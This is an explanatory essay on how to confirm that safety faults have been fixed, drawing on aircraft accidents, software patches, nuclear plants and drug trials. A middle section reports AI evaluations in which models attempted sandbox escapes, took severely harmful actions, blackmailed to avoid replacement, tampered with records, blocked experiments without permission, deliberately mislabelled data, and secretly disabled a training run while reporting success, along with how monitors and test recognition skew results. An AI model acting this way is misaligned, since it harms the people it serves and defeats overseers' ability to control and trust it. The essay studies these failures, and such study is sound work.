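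On 3 March 1974, a handler at Orly airport in Paris closed the door of this aircraft without difficulty. Nobody had taught him to check the pin through the window, and he couldn't read the instructions, which were in English and Turkish. The door blew off about ten minutes after take-off. This time the cabin was nearly full. The floor collapsed and cut the controls, and the aircraft crashed in the forest of Ermenonville, killing all 346 people on board.

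The FAA made the door modifications compulsory within days, and in 1975 it ordered changes to protect the floors of large airliners. A directive in 1972 would have given every airline a deadline and drawn more attention to the door. It might still not have saved the Turkish aircraft, because the records listed the work as complete, although an inspection of the door could have revealed that the plate was missing.

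### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. The company compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the tail, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

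The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). NBC San Diego reports that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew switched off the motor that MCAS used to push the nose down and landed safely, but they didn't record this in the maintenance log. The next morning, the same aircraft took off with another crew as Lion Air Flight 610 and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

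The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. It gave American operators three days to add to the flight manual a description of the symptoms and an instruction to switch off the motor. The directive didn't mention MCAS or require any change to the aircraft, so safety after a sensor failure still depended on the pilots, as it had on Flight 610.

FAA engineers completed a TARAM risk estimate for the 737 MAX on 3 December, and it became public a year later at a U.S. House hearing. They projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if the fault went uncorrected, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, said they had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA allowed the MAX to keep flying while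 Boeing rewrote the software.

The fleet was still small, so most of those crashes lay far in the future. If the figure of 15.4 covered 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,500 hours a year for 30 years, the rate would be one crash in about 33 million hours, far below the rate at which the FAA would consider urgent action. By the time of the Lion Air accident, airlines had probably flown the MAX for only about 200 aircraft-years, or 700,000 hours. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash by then was about 2%.

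The handbook's instructions to engineers include this comparison with past events. The comparison wouldn't have proved the estimate wrong, because engineers assess faults that have already caused trouble, and some of those faults will have done so unusually early. But the assumption about pilots was also doubtful. Two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed to handle it, the chance of a crash in two encounters would again be about 2%.

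Airlines flew the MAX for roughly 110 aircraft-years between the first accident and the second. The chance of a crash in that time was about 1% at the FAA's estimated rate, but about 40% at a rate of one crash in 200 aircraft-years. A single accident is weak evidence for the higher rate, but it was a good reason to find out whether ordinary crews could handle the failure before the aircraft carried passengers again.

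On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 soon after it left Addis Ababa, and the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots switched off the motor that adjusts the tail, as the procedure required. But they had left the engines at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

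China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the FAA waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff.

FAA engineers reviewed the 737 MAX's flight-control system for 20 months before the agency lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020. Unlike the officials who returned the Comet to service in 1954, they knew what had caused the accidents. The new software compares the readings from both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can now act only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Airlines also had to change some wiring in each aircraft, test its sensors and fly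 it once without passengers. Every pilot needed new simulator training. EASA, the European regulator, did its own review, which it widened from MCAS to the whole flight-control system and how pilots interact with it.

### Is it reasonable to fly with a known fault?

The best argument for deadlines is that grounding aircraft can lead to more deaths. In the capacitor example, grounding the fleet for two years would prevent about 0.24 expected deaths and cancel some 860,000 hours of flying. Suppose the aircraft carry an average of 50 people at 400 miles an hour. If only 1% of that travel moved to the roads, people would travel about 170 million extra miles by road, and roughly one person would die at typical American death rates.

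Engineers also need time to find the cause and design a repair that doesn't introduce another fault. Manufacturers might be slower to report problems if every report led to a grounding. The FAA issues hundreds of directives a year, so airlines could hardly operate if they had to stop flying for each one.

But if 200 directives a year each left a 1 in 220 chance of a crash before the repair, airlines could expect nearly one such crash a year. Accidents from faults with a pending directive are much rarer, which suggests that most of these faults are less dangerous than the capacitor fault.

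Accidents can happen before airlines complete a required repair. In 1987, a cargo door partly opened on a Pan Am Boeing 747, which landed safely. The following year, the FAA gave airlines up to two years to strengthen the door locks. In February 1989, a cargo door blew off a United Airlines 747 that had not yet been modified, killing nine passengers near Hawaii. The NTSB listed the lack of timely action by Boeing and the FAA among the contributing causes. One accident can't show that the deadline was unreasonable when the FAA set it, since any risk limit above zero allows for some accidents. But the Pan Am flight had already shown that the locks could fail, and the Windsor incident had shown what could happen if a cargo door came off in flight.

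The FAA never set a deadline for repairing the DC-10 fault, so the case is not evidence against deadlines. The fault had already nearly destroyed an aircraft, but the FAA relied on a voluntary repair, and the factory then recorded work that nobody had done.

The 737 MAX case is harder to explain as a good method badly applied. HSToday reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA's steps after the accidents consistent with its risk assessment process. That process let engineers turn a guess about pilots into a precise number. The House committee's Democratic staff also blamed poor technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak FAA oversight. These problems explain how the fault got into service, but the method itself still had this weakness.

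A deadline for fixing a fault is reasonable if the failure rate comes from service records, someone has tested any temporary measure, and even a pessimistic estimate of the risk stays within the limit. The deadline for the MAX did not meet the second condition and probably did not meet the third. In November 2018, the FAA could have given ordinary airline crews a false sensor reading in a simulator, without warning. If 20 crews had all coped, the rule of three would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 15%. Supporting the 1 in 100 figure would have taken about 300 crews without a failure. But if several of the first 20 had lost control, the FAA would have had a strong reason to ground the aircraft before the second crash.

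### Changes since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must examine their assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also led the National Academies to review TARAM, the FAA's risk assessment method for transport airplanes. The reviewers found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method and recommended that it designate several within six months. FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* also lists insufficient training among the problems.

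A 2024 rule gives large aircraft manufacturers until 2027 to have formal safety management systems, in which they look for hazards, assess the risks and check whether their remedies work. They must also tell other companies about hazards those companies could help to address. Another 2024 rule requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures from new airliner designs where practical, and otherwise to limit how long those failures can remain undetected.

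The 2025 draft of the TARAM handbook advises engineers to test their estimates when these depend on how reliably people will act. This advice would have been useful in 2018, but it doesn't supply the measurable data on human performance that the inspector general found the FAA lacked. AVweb reports that the FAA agreed with all seven of his office's recommendations.

In 2022, Congress required further improvements to the MAX's sensor system and crew alerts. Airlines have until three years after the FAA approves the largest version, the MAX 10, to fit them to aircraft already in service.

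The FAA acted much faster after an accident in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with similar panels until airlines had inspected them, and flights resumed about three weeks later. The decision was easier than the one in 2018 because mechanics could open each panel and see whether the bolts were in place.

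## What it takes to show that a fault has been fixed

Most repairs are harder to confirm than the presence of bolts in a 737 MAX 9 panel, because a rare fault usually goes unseen even when nobody has repaired it. "Fixed" can also mean four different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| What "fixed" may mean | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The symptom has stopped | Enough use without the failure, under the conditions that used to cause it |
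| The cause is gone | The failure returns when engineers restore the old part or code, and stops again with the new one |
| The whole class of fault is gone | A search for the same kind of mistake elsewhere, and tests that the designers of the repair had not seen |
| The correction has reached every copy | A count of the copies in use, and an inspection of the copies themselves as well as the paperwork |

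A repair can correct one fault and leave another in place, or it can be recorded but never made. Correcting the programming error behind the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler could not have prevented the last overdose in Yakima, which had a different cause. Records for the DC-10 that crashed near Paris listed its support plate as installed, but the plate was missing.

### How many uses without a failure?

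Suppose a fault appears on average once in 50,000 uses. The company releases a patch, and customers then use the product 50,000 times without encountering the fault. Even if the patch did nothing, the chance of this result would be (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, or about 37%.

| Uses without a failure | Chance if the patch did nothing | Chance if it halved the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 37% | 61% |
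| 100,000 | 14% | 37% |
| 150,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 230,000 | 1% | 10% |

By the rule of three, the company would need about 150,000 uses without a failure to reduce the chance of mistaking a useless patch for a working one to 5%. Even then, a patch that only halved the failure rate would produce the same clean record more than a fifth of the time. To show that the rate has fallen to a tenth of its old value, the company would need about 1.5 million uses without a failure.

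These figures assume that the company knows the old failure rate, but it may have seen the fault only once. Suppose the only failure came in the first 50,000 uses, and 150,000 clean uses followed the patch. If the patch did nothing, the failure was equally likely to fall anywhere in the 200,000 uses, so it had a 25% chance of falling before the patch. The company would need 950,000 clean uses to bring this chance down to 5%. With three failures in the first 150,000 uses, it would have a better idea of the old rate and would need only about 257,000 clean uses.

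Engineers can avoid most of this waiting if they learn how to trigger the fault. If it appears in half of their attempts on the old version, and the repair changed nothing, the new version would pass ten attempts in a row only once in 1,024 times. They also have to run the test on the old version, because a test that the faulty version passes can't show that the repair worked.

### When the users change instead of the product

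Engineers define software reliability as the probability of running without failure for a specified time "in a specified environment", as *Software Reliability Theory* explains. If the environment changes, the failure rate can fall without any repair.

Suppose the fault that appears once in 50,000 uses lies in a feature that customers select 1% of the time, and that it appears once in every 500 uses of that feature. After hearing about the failure, nine out of ten of those customers stop using the feature. The product now fails once in 500,000 uses, although its software is the same. A useless patch released at this point would have a 74% chance of going 150,000 uses without a failure. Those 150,000 uses would include only 150 uses of the feature, down from 1,500 before the failure became known, so the company should count how often customers use the feature.

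A change in the equipment can also make a fault seem fixed. In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), Butler Lampson recalls the Alto, an early personal computer whose memory produced errors once people ran a serious application on it. His colleagues built a second model with error correction, and it seemed to work flawlessly. After two years, they discovered that a design mistake had left a quarter of the memory with no working error correction or error detection. Nobody had noticed because the new memory chips were much better than the old ones, and most single-bit errors don't make a program fail. Error correction was therefore only part of the reason the second model seemed to work.

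The opposite can also happen when new uses expose faults that earlier users never met. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, studied faults in a large IBM operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of conditions triggering them changed. A patch that looks sound after a month has been tested only under that month's conditions, so it may still fail later.

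### Related faults and forgotten copies

In September 2014, the maintainers of Bash, a program that interprets typed commands on many of the world's servers, released a patch for a fault called Shellshock. Bash could read code from settings that other software passed to it, and an attacker could add commands to the end of such a setting that Bash would then run. The patch blocked that method, but within hours a researcher found another way to exploit the same part of the program, and others soon found more. A later patch stopped Bash from treating ordinary settings as code, which protected it even against undiscovered mistakes in that part of the program.

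A sound repair protects only the people who install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch that repaired a fault in Windows. Two months later, malicious software called WannaCry used the same fault to spread to more than 200,000 computers that lacked the patch, disrupting about a third of England's NHS trusts.

An AI company can replace a model for everyone at once if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if people have downloaded the model's files. Releasing a better-behaved successor doesn't repair the old model, so customers who stay with the old one still face its faults.

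### Adams and the faults not worth repairing

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of the company's software and concluded that a company should not repair every fault it finds. He treated each fault as causing problems at random, at its own average rate, and estimated those rates from service records. This study is the source of the data that Littlewood and Strigini cited, in which about a third of the faults each appeared only once in 5,000 years of running.

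In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) connect the finding that a small number of faults caused most of the trouble with their own results from two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in use. One explanation is that testers had examined those modules more thoroughly. Because a long list of repaired faults may mainly show where people looked, it is poor evidence about how reliable a product will be.

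Adams asked whether customers should install repairs for problems they had not yet had. A repair takes time to prepare and install, and it can introduce a new fault. Suppose it removes a fault that one customer would meet once in 5,000 years, but has a 1 in 100 chance of adding a fault that the customer would meet once in 10 years. The repair prevents 0.0002 failures a year and adds an average of 0.001, five times as many. Adams found that most of the benefit of repairs came from removing the few frequent faults, which customers discovered early. Once a product had been in use for hundreds of months, he thought the typical customer would do better to wait for a problem and then install the repair for it.

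Repairs introduce new faults often enough to matter. In 2011, Zuoning Yin and colleagues examined repairs to faults found in four large operating systems after release, and judged between 15% and 24% of the repairs faulty. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) warns that, for this reason, software reliability often doesn't improve steadily during development, which limits the use of statistical models that extrapolate the trend. *Industrial Computing Systems* (2015) notes that continual changes to a program's code keep its failure rate from falling to zero.

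Adams's advice has limits. Even a fault that one customer would almost never meet will appear somewhere if thousands run the program, and the supplier should probably repair it if it could kill someone. Average rates also don't apply to security faults. Shellshock went unnoticed for about 25 years, but once attackers knew of it, they could trigger it whenever they liked.

### What retraining changes

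An engineer who repairs an ordinary program can usually identify the lines that caused the failure, change only those lines and compare the two versions. A language model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers, called weights, and retraining adjusts a great many of them at once to make certain kinds of answer more likely. Developers can measure the change in behaviour, but they usually can't say which weights produced the old behaviour or whether it would return in a situation unlike the training examples.

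Anthropic ran into this problem with the biased reasoning of Claude Mythos 5. It could not trace the bias to a single cause, but it found a decision that probably made it worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. It trained the first partly on deliberately impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle. It trained the second without these tasks and penalised it for asking users unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

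Researchers later tested this explanation by taking a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through its training and training it on a wider set of such tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the retrained copy 2.8, and the released Mythos 5, which had developed from the same saved copy, 4.1. This is reasonably good evidence that the extra tasks help, because the retrained and released models had the same starting point. The test doesn't identify what was wrong inside the model, so nobody can check whether that fault is gone.

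Simpler remedies can also seem more effective than they are. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A developer who tested the reminder only at the moment of danger would have greatly overestimated its value in a task that runs for hundreds of steps.

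Repairs to monitoring can introduce new faults, as repairs to other software can. The monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. However, the same monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor in every case would have fixed the first failure but made the monitor miss this attack.

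### The retests of Claude

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the summer's incidents and tested its newer models on them. In one, the model had to find a hidden piece of data but could only do so by going outside the systems it had permission to attack. The researchers counted how often it did something severely harmful across 150 runs, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In another set of tasks, involving ordinary programming work, they measured how often a model tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

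| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The fall from 82% in Mythos 5 to just over 30% in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance. But Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had scored lower still, so on this measure Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model whose successors returned to roughly the earlier level. The evidence of lasting improvement is stronger for sandbox escapes, where the two newest models did better than all the others.

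Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an AI auditor ran each simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The company also doesn't know how often real work presents a model with an impossible task and unclear permissions. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first correctly stated that it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 did its damage in the original incident because it treated a real network as a simulation, and a simulated test can't show how often its successors would make that mistake.

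A third simulation copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the released models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs, so the test can detect the behaviour. But Mythos 5 also passed, so its successors' clean results on this test are no evidence of improvement.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also showed less biased reasoning than Mythos 5 in a separate test. Anthropic was not tracking that trait when it trained them, so it is very unlikely to have trained them to pass. Future results will be harder to interpret because Anthropic now runs the simulations as a standard part of testing before release and includes more impossible tasks in training. A later model could do well because it has learned to recognise this kind of exercise.

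### The blackmail fix and the summer 2026 study

In 2025 experiments in which models learned that someone planned to replace them, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on that evaluation. According to The Next Web (2026), the company said it had eliminated the behaviour from its production models, which is a much broader claim than a perfect score on one set of scenarios.

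Anthropic's experiments show that a model can do well on a test for a fault and still misbehave elsewhere. Researchers trained a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very like the test, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples to include the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They then tried training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This worked as well on the test with a small fraction of the data. Unlike training on the test-like scenarios, it also improved results on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

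The perfect scores are also open to some doubt. In the document published with Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to report full results for these scenarios because the model often said it was being tested. The company wrote that it did not trust the scenarios to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. In a later experiment, researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4.5 came out shortly before Haiku 4.5, so this doesn't contradict the company's claim, but it shows that a score of zero can partly reflect a model's recognition of the test.

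Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other ways in which models from several companies might act against the people they work for or help them do harm. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes four: secretly sabotaging work, helping a user conceal fraud, deliberately mislabelling data, and coaching an employee to leak confidential information. None of these is the blackmail that Anthropic had tested for, so the study doesn't show that the blackmail fix failed.

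The behaviour of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 shows that the fix had not removed the wider class of fault. In one simulation, a company founder asked Opus 4.6 to help hide a payment to himself, and it tampered with the records in 8 of 20 runs. In another, it blocked or changed an experiment it objected to in 13 of 20 runs, without permission, although it told the team. Opus 4.5 tried to raise a confidential safety concern outside the company and, after its attempts failed, helped an employee to do so. Both models came out after Haiku 4.5 and before Anthropic reported the perfect scores.

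In the mislabelling tests, models judged whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when the researchers said the correct one would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and 17% of the time when they said the opposite label would be penalised. Stricter labelling instructions cut the errors from 86% to 7%, but the model then gave no usable label 76% of the time, mostly because it declined to choose. Declining is permissible and much better than answering falsely, but the model was still not a reliable judge. Anthropic's retests also depend on AI auditors and graders, so the same kind of fault could affect the evidence that a repair worked.

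The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use or rank the models fairly. Also, with only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaved could still do so about one time in seven.

### Withdraw the system or release the fix?

Suppose an online service handles a million requests a day and fails on one in 50,000, or 20 a day. Its engineers have a patch that they think has an 80% chance of working, and testing it would take ten days. If the company leaves the old version running during the test, it should expect 200 failures. Releasing the patch immediately would prevent about 160 of them on average, as long as it introduced no new fault. Withdrawing the service would prevent all 200, but ten million requests would go unserved.

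Withdrawal is most justified when a failure could kill people and nobody can be confident of the cause. The passengers who flew on the modified Comets in 1954 were in effect testing repairs for the wrong fault. Withdrawal is also sensible when people can easily use something else. For example, OpenAI could return ChatGPT users to the earlier version of GPT-4o while it worked out why the update produced flattering responses.

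The argument for releasing a fix at once is that people can be harmed while it is held back, particularly if attackers already know about the fault. Real use also provides evidence much faster than laboratory testing. At a million requests a day, the service would run the patched version 150,000 times in less than four hours.

However, sending an update to everyone at once is risky. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the computers needed repair by hand. If the company in the example gave its patch to 1% of users for a day, it would have about 10,000 uses in which to notice a serious new fault. It could then release the patch to everyone and keep checking whether the original fault had gone. Keeping the patch at 1% until it had passed 150,000 uses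 would take 15 days, during which the old version would fail about 300 times.

Releasing a fix and monitoring it works only if someone would notice the failure. Anthropic has added monitors that stop a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In the company's tests, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. Other failures are much harder to notice. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of a training experiment and then reported that the run had completed successfully. It disclosed this only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved settings. A company that released a fix for that behaviour and waited for complaints could receive none even if the fault remained.

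## How nuclear power and medicine learn from operating experience

Nuclear plant operators and drug companies also have to find faults that nobody complains about. Their industries have reporting systems much like aviation's, and hospitals have copied aviation directly, but the results have varied widely. Comparing the results helps show which parts of aviation's practice matter.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

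On 24 September 1977, a false signal at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant in Ohio, interrupted the supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve then stuck open because its control circuit lacked a relay, according to a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator. The pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to another NRC document.

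A gauge on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, misled the operators. Water was escaping through the valve, but steam forming elsewhere pushed up the tank's water level. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they shut off the pumps that were adding emergency cooling water. After about 20 minutes, they realised that the valve was open, and they closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and nobody was hurt.

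Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, this one running at 97% of full power. A light on the control panel showed only that the relief valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They also cut back the emergency water because the pressuriser seemed too full. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Derivan (2014), the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse on the night of the 1977 event, defended the crew in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*.

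The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that both the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC had looked into the Davis-Besse event, but neither had told other plants what operators should do. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had written in a memo that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, fuel damage would have been possible, "perhaps probable". He wanted the company to tell operators to leave the emergency pumps running. Colleagues in another department worried that this might cause other problems, and the company had still not settled the question when the accident happened.

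United Airlines investigated its crew's near miss in 1974 but did not recognise the wider danger. Someone did understand the danger at Babcock & Wilcox, and wrote it down. Only nine of the company's reactors were operating in the United States, at six sites, so a single letter could have reached every operator, but nobody was responsible for making sure one was sent.

### Scoring near misses

In 1978, a group of scientists reviewing the NRC's risk studies recommended that the agency analyse events that could have led to a serious accident. The NRC started its precursor programme the following year. Analysts rank events with two measures, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

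When something such as a power cut disrupts a running plant, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor's core. They use a computer model of the plant, treating the equipment that failed during the event as failed and giving everything else its usual chance of failing.

If the plant was running normally with a hidden fault, they calculate how much the fault added to the risk while it lasted:

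added risk = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted

Suppose a plant's yearly chance of core damage is normally 1 in 100,000 and rises to 5 in 100,000 when an emergency generator doesn't work. If the generator is broken for 94 days before anyone notices, the added risk is 4 in 100,000 × 94/365, or about 1 in 100,000.

| Result | Classification |
|---|---|
| Hidden fault adding at least 1 in a million | Precursor |
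| Disruption with a probability of at least 1 in a million, or above the plant's own threshold if that is higher | Precursor |
| Either kind, at least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| Either kind, at least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The plant's own threshold is the probability of core damage after it permanently loses both its feedwater and the condenser, which normally removes heat from the steam.

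Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes a transformer that failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana on 21 March 2024. The reactor shut down automatically. The fire also damaged a second transformer, which cut off outside power to one of the plant's two sets of safety equipment, and an emergency generator took over. Analysts therefore modelled a shutdown with a partial loss of outside power and assumed the remaining equipment had its normal chances of failure. They estimated a 6 in a million chance of core damage.

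Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. In July, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power, and that event did count, at 4 in a million. Because thresholds differ between plants, the events counted as precursors are not always the riskiest ones.

The totals can also mislead. The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter found no significant trend in the number of precursors and took this as a sign that the industry's safety programmes and the NRC's oversight were working. The lack of a trend is weak evidence about the most dangerous events, because so few occur. If the expected number of important precursors had doubled from two per decade to four, there would still be about a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer.

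The method is still a good defence against outcome bias, because an event's score doesn't depend on how relieved people felt when it ended safely. Analysts later put the chance of core damage in the 1977 Davis-Besse event at about 7%. If that estimate had been available at the time, it would have been hard to confine to an internal memo.

### Inspection by competitors

After Three Mile Island, power companies feared that one more accident could shut down the whole industry. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which studies reports from individual plants and tells the others what to change. Its inspectors then check whether those plants have made the changes, a step that was missing in 1978.

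INPO's teams include experienced staff from other power companies. They visit each plant about every two years, watch people work, and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare, so a poor grade is embarrassing. It can also cost the company money, because the companies' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

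Confidentiality is meant to help staff speak freely to inspectors, but it also keeps outsiders from pressing a company to act on criticism they never see. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC closed it in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and several top executives left. Joseph Rees, who described these events in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, concluded that INPO's private pressure worked partly because it was backed by the regulator's power.

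American reactors had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980, but most now go a year without one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, although operators also gained experience and the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

### The hole in the reactor lid

All these arrangements were in place when Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling in February 2002. Workers were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor, when it unexpectedly moved. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported that only a thin steel liner, bent by the pressure, still held in the coolant.

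An NRC spokesman said that emergency systems could have kept the Davis-Besse reactor cool if the liner had broken, but nobody had adequately checked those systems. As the campaign group Public Citizen pointed out, the NRC's own inspectors reached a preliminary finding in July 2003 that the plant's emergency cooling had serious defects and might not have worked properly.

There had been many warnings. French engineers found a leaking nozzle at the Bugey plant in 1991, and France began replacing its reactor lids. The American industry concluded that such cracks would grow slowly and that staff would see deposits of boric acid long before a leak became dangerous. Staff at Davis-Besse did see deposits, but blamed them on familiar leaks from joints above the lid. From 1999, rust particles in the air clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors. A report by the GAO, the audit office of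 the US Congress, includes a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector had seen in 2000. Engineers had proposed cutting larger inspection openings in 1990, but the company kept postponing the work.

In 2001, after other American plants found cracks, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but accepted a compromise. According to the campaign group NIRS (2002), the company brought the date forward to 16 February and promised temporary measures, with an estimate of how much each would reduce the risk of core damage. Those estimates covered cracked nozzles but not the hole in the reactor lid, which nobody knew about yet.

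The precursor programme had the same limitation, because its analysts can score only the faults that somebody has found. They later put the risk from the lid and the plant's other defects at about 6 in 1,000, among the highest scores since Three Mile Island. INPO's inspectors hadn't found the hole on their visits either. They knew a great deal about running reactors, but they belonged to an industry that had already decided these leaks would be easy to spot.

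### Why drug trials miss rare harms

Regulators approve most drugs after trials on a few thousand people. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one in 1,000, so trials are likely to miss some rarer side effects. Even a side effect that does appear in a trial can be hard to recognise if people also get the same illness without the drug.

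In trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 who did not get it. Because the vaccinated group was larger, it would have been expected to have about four of the six cases even if the vaccine had no effect. American regulators licensed the vaccine in August 1998.

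By July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine. Health officials recommended suspending its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the extra risk at roughly 1 in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants.

Trials also tend to leave out frail people, pregnant women and patients who take several other drugs, and many last only a few months. Harms that take years to develop or mainly affect these groups may therefore first appear after approval.

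### From reports to signals

Most countries have a spontaneous reporting system, in which doctors, patients and companies tell the regulator when they suspect a drug has caused harm. Many governments set up these systems after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its withdrawal in 1961. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now receives about two million reports a year.

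People report only a small share of harmful drug side effects. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with other records and found that, in the typical study, 94% of cases went unreported. Regulators also can't calculate how often a drug causes harm from the reports alone, because the reports don't show how many people took it.

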